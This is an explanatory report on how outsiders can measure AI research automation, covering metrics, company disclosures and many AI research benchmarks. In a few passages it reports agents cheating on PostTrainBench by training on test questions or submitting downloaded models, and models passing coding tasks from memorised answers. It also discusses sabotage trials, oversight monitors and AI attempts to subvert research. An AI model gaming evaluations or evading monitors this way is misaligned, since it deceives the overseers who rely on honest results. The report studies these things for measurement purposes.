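# Public indicators of AI research automation and of how broad AI capability gains are

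## What counts as automation of AI research, and what can be measured

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to carry out parts of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run. The companies that build the most capable models already use them to help build the next ones, and OpenAI has announced that it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) quotes the computer scientist I. J. Good, who predicted in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". The report is based on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It describes some observers as seeing current practice as the early stage of the process Good described, while others think it is more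 like the move from paper to digital spreadsheets.

People outside the companies have to judge between these views using benchmark results, company disclosures, surveys, experiments and indices that combine several of them. These sources measure different things, which are easy to confuse.

Definitions of AI research automation differ. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper led from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts any use of AI to carry out part of the research process, whether or not it speeds up progress. The second definition suits measurement better, because the first makes it true by definition that automation speeds up progress. Definitions of "AI research" differ too. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of better chips, which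 other writers leave out. So when a company reports that AI does some percentage of its research, the figure depends on what the company counts as research.

### The work, task by task

In an early study of what AI researchers do, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. *Automation of AI R&D* sorts their work into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, meaning coding and debugging, but they disagreed about how far it would go. Two thought that AI agents would write and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could cover half or more of their own work. Another called a productivity improvement of 20–50% an extremely optimistic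 upper bound.

The forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, but an observation about how the researchers spent their time remains more useful. High-level planning took up relatively few of their hours, yet the productivity of whole projects depended on it. One participant warned that the effect of automation could therefore be much larger, or much smaller, than a count of automated hours would suggest.

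Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is much more detailed, dividing the work into over sixty tasks. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 US jobs and their tasks that economists use to study automation, but it is too coarse for AI research. One task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which describes nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's staff compiled their list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and split a task wherever they thought AI might take over its parts at very different times. The tasks fall into six phases, which Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The "run" phase includes monitoring training runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping the models that serve users stable.

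Each task has an automation level from 0 to 5. The right-hand column shows what each level might look like for an engineer who watches over a large training run and has to rescue it when something goes wrong. This is the kind of task on Epoch AI's list, but the examples for each level are only illustrations.

| Level | Epoch AI's description, shortened | Watching over a training run |
|---|---|---|
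| 0 | Not used | The engineer reads the logs and error curves alone. |
| 1 | Marginal: occasional convenience | The engineer sometimes asks a chatbot what an error message means. |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts, human drives and reviews everything | AI flags odd patterns in the logs; the engineer checks each one, finds the cause and repairs it. |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction | AI traces a fault and drafts a repair on request; the engineer decides whether to rewind the run and puts the pieces together. |
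| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a high-level request | Told to keep the run healthy, AI finds the fault and prepares the restart; the engineer supervises and approves. |
| 5 | Autonomous: little or no human involvement | AI keeps the run going from start to finish. |

Epoch AI's staff assigned the ratings themselves and call them quite subjective. The levels have an order but no fixed spacing, so the step from 3 to 4 may not equal the step from 1 to 2. An average over sixty tasks also mixes hour-long chores with decisions that steer a year of work. Some tasks may disappear before AI ever does them. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo of key takeaways, which AI systems may not need if they share information in some other way. The list is also built from human workflows, so it would miss progress that future systems make by methods very different from human research. It works well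 for showing which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers and which it doesn't.

### Capability, automation, uplift and acceleration

Discussions of AI research automation tend to conflate four quantities. Capability is what a model can do in a test. The automation level, just described, is how much of the real work AI does. Uplift is how many times more work a person or team gets done with AI than without it. Acceleration is an increase in the rate at which AI systems improve, whatever its cause.

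Each of these can happen without leading to the next. A model may pass a coding test and still do little real work, because the company does not let it access production systems or because the real task comes with vague goals and a million lines of surrounding code. AI may do a large share of the work but save little time if people spend the hours they gain checking its output; Toner and colleagues point to one study in which AI tools in some cases slowed programmers down. A team may get much more done and still have to wait for the same scarce chips to run its experiments. Acceleration can also happen without automation, because companies buy more computing power and train larger models.

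Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that public benchmarks show a good deal about AI capability but cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. It says that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic is right about the benchmarks, though it is also the supplier of such evidence about itself.

### Why the quantities come apart: Amdahl's law

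Some of the gap is plain arithmetic. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work, and AI makes 80 of those hours go ten times faster. The 80 hours shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the project takes 28 hours. As a fraction of the original time that is 0.2 + 0.08, and the whole goes 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the original working time by a factor *s*, the overall speed-up is

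1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 hours, so the speed-up in this example can't exceed fivefold. The work AI doesn't do also becomes a larger share of the shortened project, at 20 of 28 hours, or 71%. Researchers could then truthfully report that AI has transformed their work and that they spend most of their time on things AI does not do.

The share *p* is a share of time, so it can't be calculated from the number of tasks, out of sixty, on which AI "leads". A speed-up in people's work also doesn't shorten the whole project by the same factor. If people's work took up half of a project's duration and waiting for experiments took up the other half, making the work 3.6 times faster would make the whole project about 1.6 times faster.

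As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Amdahl's law is usually cited as a reason to expect slow change, but it also gives reason to worry. With a very fast AI, raising the automated share of time from 80% to 90% raises the maximum speedup from 5 to 10 times, and reaching 95% raises it to 20 times, so the last few tasks matter far more than the first few dozen. Chan and colleagues conclude that automating a final bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while the metrics barely move. Partial automation can also have a large effect. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the project goes 3.6 times faster even though people still do the other fifth. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, criticizes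 the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

The formula assumes a fixed set of tasks, an assumption on which experts disagree. Toner and colleagues describe several views among workshop participants. In one, AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks, each gain helps to produce the next, and progress explodes. In a variant, automation spreads just as far, but the research yields too little to sustain this feedback loop, and capabilities level off. Participants who reasoned from Amdahl's law expected some tasks, such as setting up new research programmes, to hold back the rest. Others expected the set of tasks to grow as people repeatedly found new kinds of work that AI could not yet do.

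People disagree about whether the tasks that AI has not yet taken over differ in kind from those it has. Companies may have automated the work that is easy to specify and check, in which case fast progress so far only means that progress will stall sooner. Or the remaining obstacles may be shallow. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, which one side took as a sign of limited intelligence and the other as a fault in the software tools. Both sides can explain away contrary evidence for a long time, and the workshop concluded that data may not settle the dispute in advance. Any single indicator should therefore be interpreted cautiously, but indicators are still worth collecting.

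### What a test score can and cannot show

Most public evidence is about capability, and most of that comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks let testers compare models on the same work, and they are easy to repeat. Because capability usually comes before adoption, they can also give early warning. They have some well-known weaknesses, however.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Anthropic reports that success rates on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, went from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. Once a benchmark is saturated, flat scores don't show whether models are still improving.

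The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses, so a higher score may come from a better harness rather than a better model. Such a gain probably still counts as progress in automating real work, since companies also use models inside this kind of software, but differences between harnesses make it harder to compare the models themselves.

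Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. Many research benchmarks draw on public code, competitions and published papers, which developers also collect for training. Toner and colleagues write that the best material for a realistic test of AI research is a real company's codebase and its records of past experiments. Outsiders cannot use that material if it is private, and models may have trained on it if it is public.

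A genuine gain on a benchmark can be narrow or broad. It is narrow if the score rises while performance elsewhere hardly changes, which can happen when developers train a model on tasks much like those in the test. A broad gain is an improvement of similar size across different kinds of task, including tasks the developers did not train for. The distinction matters for AI research because the benchmarks cover the work unevenly. Toner and colleagues arrange the work as a ladder with four rungs: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the upper two. A narrow gain in engineering would give little reason to expect progress higher up, whereas a broad gain would give some. Distinguishing the two requires results from many benchmarks, which composite scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index combine, and preferably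 from some tests that developers had no chance to prepare for.

### Fourteen proposed metrics

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, of four types, to fill the gaps that benchmarks leave. Some measure automation itself, and others measure its effects on AI progress and on human oversight.

Five measures come from experiments: AI scores on research tasks; comparisons of people alone, AI alone and mixed teams; trials of whether a company's oversight would catch an AI system told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or cheating on tasks; and the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score. The last is the closest on the list to a direct measure of AI progress, but it doesn't identify the cause, because better data or larger training runs can produce the same fall.

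Two measures come from surveys of staff about their productivity and about AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run. Surveys are easy to run, but METR's reviewers note that their own research has shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Operational records would provide three more measures: how researchers divide their time, how often AI-produced work turns out to have defects, and how often AI systems try to subvert real research. The time records seem especially useful. If researchers moved from writing code and running experiments to directing AI and reviewing its output, Chan and colleagues would regard that as strong evidence of automation, which no benchmark could provide.

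The remaining four metrics describe the organisation: the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, the division of computing power among activities, compute spending as a percentage of all research spending, and the list of actions that AI systems may take without human approval. Each is hard to interpret alone. The compute share of spending rises when AI replaces labour, but also when chips become more expensive or a company trains a bigger model. Automation may reduce headcount, but headcount can also rise as long as people remain the bottleneck and each of them becomes more valuable. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting the metrics together.

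### What companies disclose

Companies hold nearly all of this information, and Toner and colleagues describe what the public gets as "patchy, voluntary releases". They write that companies often have little incentive to spend resources on collecting the data, and that what companies do collect may be commercially sensitive, since the way a company fits AI into its research can be part of its advantage. Companies may also share selectively, to support a story that attracts investors. Chan and colleagues mention that a company might instead understate automation for fear of government intervention. Outsiders therefore cannot correct the published figures by discounting them a fixed amount, because they do not know whether the figures are too high or too low.

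As of January 2026, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's law on frontier AI transparency had done little to make such indicators public. Stricter requirements could help, but Toner and colleagues warn that they could also put lawyers in charge of what companies now tell governments informally.

Disclosure has grown since then. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of the company's own research work on Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the release also gave the share of Anthropic's research computing that went to safety in one sample week and the share of AI agents' decisions that an automatic monitor blocked. The table compares the fourteen proposals with the public record. Entries marked "none" are based on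 Chan and colleagues' account of March 2026, and companies may have released something since.

| Proposed metric | Public figures |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Yes, regularly |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Yes, in company reports on new models |
| People, AI and mixed teams compared | A few related studies |
| Computing power for a fixed score | Estimates by outside researchers |
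| Staff views on productivity | Occasional, in company reports on new models |
| Researcher headcount and performance | Some headcount data from public sources such as LinkedIn |
| Computing power by activity | Partial: outside estimates from spending, and Anthropic's safety share for one week |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Partial: Anthropic's rate of blocked agent decisions, which is not a count of such attempts |
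| Sabotage trials of oversight | Related tests, none specific to a company's own systems |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions; researchers' time; defects in AI-produced work; compute share of spending; AI permission lists | None |

The public record covers capability most fully and has less on daily practice inside the companies. Outside assessors with inside access could fill some of the gap, but the company may restrict what they publish, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the assessment. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR reports that even with full access to that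 evidence, both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

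## Benchmarks made of AI research tasks

Some parts of AI research are easy to test. A computer can check within minutes whether a model has repaired a bug, but it may take years to find out whether someone chose a good research question. Benchmark designers started with software repairs and have since moved on to rerunning published studies, building machine-learning systems and designing ways to train models. The best systems now score near the maximum on the older tests and well below it on the newest. Part of that difference comes from problems with the tests themselves, such as faulty questions and scoring scales that are hard to compare.

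### Fixing software

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the repair, and writes a change to the code. The change must pass hidden tests, including some that failed before the original repair and others that already passed. The only human comparison is the repair the project's programmers wrote. According to *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), language models alone solved under 5% of the problems, while agents, which can run code and try again, solved over 30%.

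OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and published the best 500 in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to February 2026, the top score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. Usually the tests required details that the problem statement never mentioned. In one case they required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed.

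About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score 84%, so the top score of 80.9% was already close to the practical maximum.

OpenAI also found evidence that models can pass unfair tests by remembering the answers. All three models it tested, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, its written reasoning referred to the release notes of a later version of the software, which named the parameter that the hidden tests required. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

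Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by a researcher classed 200 tasks as broken, human engineers classed 249, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. A separate audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% is higher partly because it includes tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records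 of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves only the sound ones can score at most 70%. The best model scored higher, so it must have passed some broken tasks, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or prior exposure to the answers. But the score rose by 57 points, and broken tasks can account for at most 30 of them. At least 27 points must come from sound tasks, though models may have seen the answers to some of those too.

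### Reproducing published results

CORE-Bench, by Siegel and colleagues, tests whether agents can rerun published studies. Its 270 tasks come from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science, and have three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, the agent has only the code, the data and a short file of instructions. It must install the right software, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the output, such as a model's accuracy after ten rounds of training. The agent fails the task if it gets any answer wrong. The best agent in 2024 passed 21% of the hardest tasks.

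By 2026 several systems scored close to 100%, but much of the difference between scores came from the harness. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 passed 51% of the tasks with CORE-Agent, the harness made for the benchmark, and 95% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task with CORE-Agent, so the older harness did not lower all models' scores equally.

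The choice of harness can also distort the record of progress on the benchmark. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported a score of 26.7% for GPT-5 with CORE-Agent. Nadgir and colleagues later measured 84.6% for the same model with Codex CLI, on a corrected set of tasks. Someone comparing the two figures might wrongly conclude that models had improved greatly in a few months.

Nadgir and colleagues found errors in 15 of the 45 hardest tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer already present in a supplied file. Earlier agents had rarely got far enough to run into these problems. The corrected benchmark has 39 tasks, and its top score is 100%. To test whether the skill carried over to other fields, they also wrote 19 new tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics. Two of the twelve agent set-ups they tried passed all 19, which suggests that the high scores did not depend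 on familiarity with the original fields. With so few tasks, though, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 83%.

Even an agent with a perfect score on CORE-Bench has worked under favourable conditions, because Siegel and colleagues used only papers whose code they could already run successfully, most of it in under 45 minutes. In a 2022 challenge, independent researchers could fully reproduce only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data. When a paper's results can't be reproduced, an agent has to tell a flaw in the paper from a mistake of its own, which CORE-Bench doesn't test. There is some reason to doubt that agents would do this well. When Nadgir and colleagues asked agents how confident they were in their answers, their average confidence was 32%, although 93% of the answers were right, and they were no more confident in their correct answers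 than in their wrong ones.

In a small randomized experiment on 20 papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that people working with an AI agent reproduced results about twice as fast as people working alone. The true difference was probably larger, because a fifth of the people working alone hit the three-hour limit before finishing.

*PaperBench* (2025) is harder because the agent must reproduce an AI paper from scratch. Researchers who wrote the original papers helped write marking schemes that divide each reproduction into many small requirements. A language model marks each requirement as met or not met, and the score is a weighted sum of these marks, so an agent can earn credit for a partial reproduction. The human baseline comes from experiments with eight people. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) reports that the basic agents in the original tests improved little after the first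 hour. A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, marks the code without running it. It is useful for testing whether an agent has understood a method, but code that looks right can still produce the wrong result.

### Machine-learning engineering

People compete on the website Kaggle to build the most accurate model for a given dataset, for example to recognize cacti in aerial photographs. MLE-bench, a benchmark from OpenAI, consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), an experienced engineer would need under two hours for 22 of them, two to ten hours for 38 and more than ten hours for the remaining 15. An agent normally has 24 hours for each. The agent's score is the percentage of competitions in which its entry would have won a medal against the original human competitors.

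The highest score so far on all 75 competitions comes from *Pro² Agent* (2026), which won medals in 76.0% of them, including 19 golds. It had 48 hours per competition, and the figure comes from a single run. Scores again depend a lot on the harness. Two systems that use the same model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 50.7% and 64.4% with 24 hours each. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) reports an even bigger effect on the 22 easiest competitions, where one system won medals in 40.9% on a first attempt and in 77.3% after building up a store of reusable skills. This is a reasonable way to work, since human engineers also improve with experience, but the higher figure may not indicate how the system would do on a competition unlike the ones it had practised on.

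Medals are also a crude measure. *MLE-World* (2026) points out that an entry scoring 0.99996 in the cactus competition wins no medal, because 150 human teams have perfect scores of 1.0. In the paper's experiments, one method won twice as many gold medals as another but did worse on average and produced a valid entry less often (78% of the time against 96%). The paper recommends measuring the percentage of human entries that an agent beats.

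MLE-bench compares agents with whoever entered each competition. RE-Bench, a set of seven automatically scored research-engineering problems, allows a more direct comparison with humans. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as designed to compare agents with human experts under time limits. The time limits matter because an agent can try many more solutions in an hour than a person can, and the result may depend heavily on how long both have.

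### Training models and designing algorithms

A winning Kaggle entry rarely contributes to the next AI model. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that competitors mostly win by preparing data well and combining existing methods, without changing the learning algorithm. Several newer benchmarks test work closer to what AI companies do.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant. A base model can only continue a text. Each agent gets ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, to improve a small base model's score on a particular test. The benchmark uses four base models and seven tests, covering areas such as mathematics, coding and medical advice. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models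 without post-training and 51.1% for the developers' own post-trained versions.

Part of the agents' gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models a few worked examples, without any training, the average score rose to 18.1%. The agents' gains were also very uneven. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the score on function calling (writing correct commands for other software) from 1.5% to 75.9%, but raised the score on competition mathematics only from 1.7% to 5.0%.

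The official models are an awkward human baseline. Their developers had an enormous advantage because they used thousands of chip-hours, but they were building general-purpose models, while an agent only had to do well on one test. In one case, an agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. This was a real engineering success on a narrow target, but it doesn't show that the agent could have produced Google's general-purpose model.

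Newer models do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5% with one of the base models, Qwen3-4B, whose official version scores 44.8%. These figures cover a single base model, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier averages. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the official version on function calling and came fairly close on most other tests, but it scored only 13.6% on creative writing, compared with 49.2% for the official version.

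Rank and colleagues also caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own. A language model checks for this, and any agent it flags receives only the base model's score, so the results depend partly on how good the checker is. Overfitting to the benchmark is also a concern. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems built to raise scores on PostTrainBench and presents a way to generate large numbers of similar tasks for training models. Future gains on the benchmark may therefore be weaker evidence about AI research in general.

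AI4AI-Bench is about the learning algorithm. Chi and colleagues collected ten research projects, each with a working method for training or modifying a model, and gave agents four hours to improve the method. The agent submits only code. The testers then run that code from scratch for up to twelve hours and measure the resulting model with a test that the agent could not use. A score of 0.1 means that the agent did as well as the original method, and 1.0 is the best result possible in principle. Above 0.1, the score is

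0.1 + 0.9 × (improvement achieved / largest possible improvement).

One task is to remove parts of a language model while keeping it good at predicting text. The benchmark measures prediction by perplexity, which is 1 when prediction is perfect and higher when it is worse. Scores are based on the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 0 for perfect prediction. If an agent reduces perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2, the logarithm falls from 3.98 to 2.79. This is 30% of the possible improvement, so the agent scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.30, or 0.37.

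Across 29 combinations of model, harness and effort setting, the average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. More than two fifths of the attempts left the method worse than before. The scale is harsh, so these results are less bad than they sound. Nobody could score 1.0 on the task just described, because no model can predict real text perfectly. There is also no human baseline to show what an expert would manage in four hours.

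The changes the agents tried are more informative than their average score. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 only adjusted settings such as the length of training. The other 122 changed how the model learns or what it learns from, and they scored 0.226 on average, against 0.126 for the rest. Chi and colleagues take this as evidence that agents would do better if they tried deeper changes more often. That may be right, but agents with more time to reason made such changes more often and also scored higher, so part of the difference in scores may come from how capable the set-ups were.

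In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents work over longer periods. They gave seven models 36 tasks, such as making software for AI chips run faster, with time limits of two to twelve hours. Agents start each task from a deliberately poor solution and get a score from 0 to 1 based on how their result compares with that solution and with an expert's. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with an average of 0.739. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 on average scores but only 0.122 on each model's best of three attempts. Weaker models could often find good solutions, but they did so less reliably.

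Li and colleagues also scored parts of the process separately. All seven models scored well on producing working code (0.88 to 0.97). They differed more in how quickly they found a promising direction (0.47 to 0.61) and in how well they kept their progress and recovered from setbacks (0.77 to 0.93). Language models then judged each model's best solution to each task and rated only three of 252 as new methods. A human engineer might also have used known methods on these tasks, because the scoring rewards performance, not originality. Still, the finding is consistent with AI4AI-Bench, where agents mostly adjusted what was already there.

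### Anthropic's tests of its own models

Anthropic has tested its own models on AI research tasks. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that Claude is already better than people at running well-defined experiments and is improving at choosing what to do next. The three results it cites support this to very different degrees.

Anthropic tests every new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster, and could speed it up further with more time. Because the task stays the same, the results are useful for comparing models. However, the size of the speed-up depends heavily on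 how inefficient the starting code was, and even an excellent model might gain only a few per cent on code that engineers had already tuned well. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a larger project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score measures how much of the gap researchers close between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when it learns from correct answers. If these are 60% and 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% closes half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and a group of Claude agents closed 97%.

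The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments themselves, which makes this more impressive than the code test. They worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people combined, and the computing cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always had a number to improve. The resulting method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products. This is also a single successful project that Anthropic chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often such projects succeed.

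The third test is about judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude at which the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. It judged the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

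The test includes only moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so almost any sensible alternative has a good chance of winning, and these percentages don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common in real research, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would win 42% overall, but the actual mix is unknown. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because the selection is the same for both models. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, so models have probably improved at this task, but it is hard to say by how much.

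### Research without an automatic score

The agents in Anthropic's supervision project could always measure their progress toward the goal. Much research has no such measure, and one way to test AI on it has been to submit AI-written papers to conferences. Sakana's AI Scientist produced three papers for a workshop, one of which scored above the threshold for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because developers can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and because peer review is erratic. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

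Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when data has changed in ways that could mislead a model. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. It could search the internet, but the original papers' findings weren't online yet. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference.

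They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Nine out of eleven collaborators on the project had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' initial ideas were also reasonable and resembled those of the human researchers.

The agents' problems began when their first experiments failed. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, often after small tests with artificial data, and spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that the problem had no solution of the kind it had looked for. Both used less than half of their $3,000 budget. When AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their papers were not good enough, the agents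 added caveats and narrowed their claims, but rarely went back to try another approach.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading and had their own views on how to answer the question. The agents had much less time and computing power than the original researchers, although they did not use all that they had. Some of the core team, as they acknowledge, are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. To check whether their harness explained the agents' failure to make an original contribution, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex. This agent made better use of real data, but it used up its whole budget in just over two days and also made no original contribution. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in AI research Anthropic had deliberately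 limited.

This study is compatible with Anthropic's supervision result. Agents may be very good at research when they can measure their progress but poor at it when they have to judge for themselves whether an approach is promising. The studies also used different models and amounts of work, so the missing score may not be the only reason their results differ.

The bigger disagreement is about how much open-ended research matters. Anthropic argues that major new ideas in AI come years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that can only improve a known metric could still speed up AI development a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research, and their experiment could not settle this.

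### Which parts of research have tests

Automatically scored tasks are well suited to training, because developers can let a model attempt thousands of similar tasks and reward it whenever the score rises. Chi and colleagues chose a scale with many small steps partly because it would be useful for this kind of training. Scores on such tests are therefore likely to rise faster than general research ability, and the tests are likely to saturate sooner.

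The table matches the tests to the six phases of AI research in Epoch AI's list of tasks. The matches are approximate because most tests involve more than one phase.

| Phase | Main tests | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | None; Anthropic's next-step test covers small choices within a session | Setting goals and dividing staff and computing power among projects |
| Design | AI4AI-Bench, PostTrainBench, shadow evaluations | Experiments at the scale of the largest models |
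| Build | SWE-bench, PaperBench, MLE-bench, RE-Bench, Anthropic's code test | Large private codebases |
| Run | CORE-Bench, PostTrainBench | Long training runs, large computing clusters, models in public use |
| Analyze | *Beyond Final Scores*, shadow evaluations | Judging which surprising results to trust when there is no score |
| Communicate | Shadow evaluations | Explaining results to colleagues and people who make decisions |

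Building has by far the best coverage. In the "run" phase, agents typically look after one chip for a few hours, which is very different from keeping thousands of chips working for weeks. Some newer benchmarks fill other gaps. In *EvalResearchBench* (2026), agents design tests for other AI models and are scored on how well the results agree with a reference panel's. Some of the comparisons stay hidden until the end, and agents whose tests did well on the visible ones did not always do well on the hidden ones. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) combines 18 machine-learning research tasks with 12 measures of how agents explore possible solutions, which could help show why an agent fails.

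None of these tests properly covers the "decide" phase. To score a company's choice of project, testers would need to know what would have happened if it had spent its computing power on a different one. They could try both options for small experiments, but hardly anyone could afford to do that for a large training run.

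## Task length as a measure of autonomous work

METR tries to measure how large a piece of work someone could hand over to an AI system, which medal counts and speed-up factors don't show. Its measure, a model's time horizon, is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would take.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR explains in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that it chose task length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single step. The time experts needed for a task also predicted quite well whether a model would succeed at it.

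### From task results to a horizon

The tasks come from RE-Bench, a larger set called HCAST, and a set of short software tasks, some of which take a person only seconds. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

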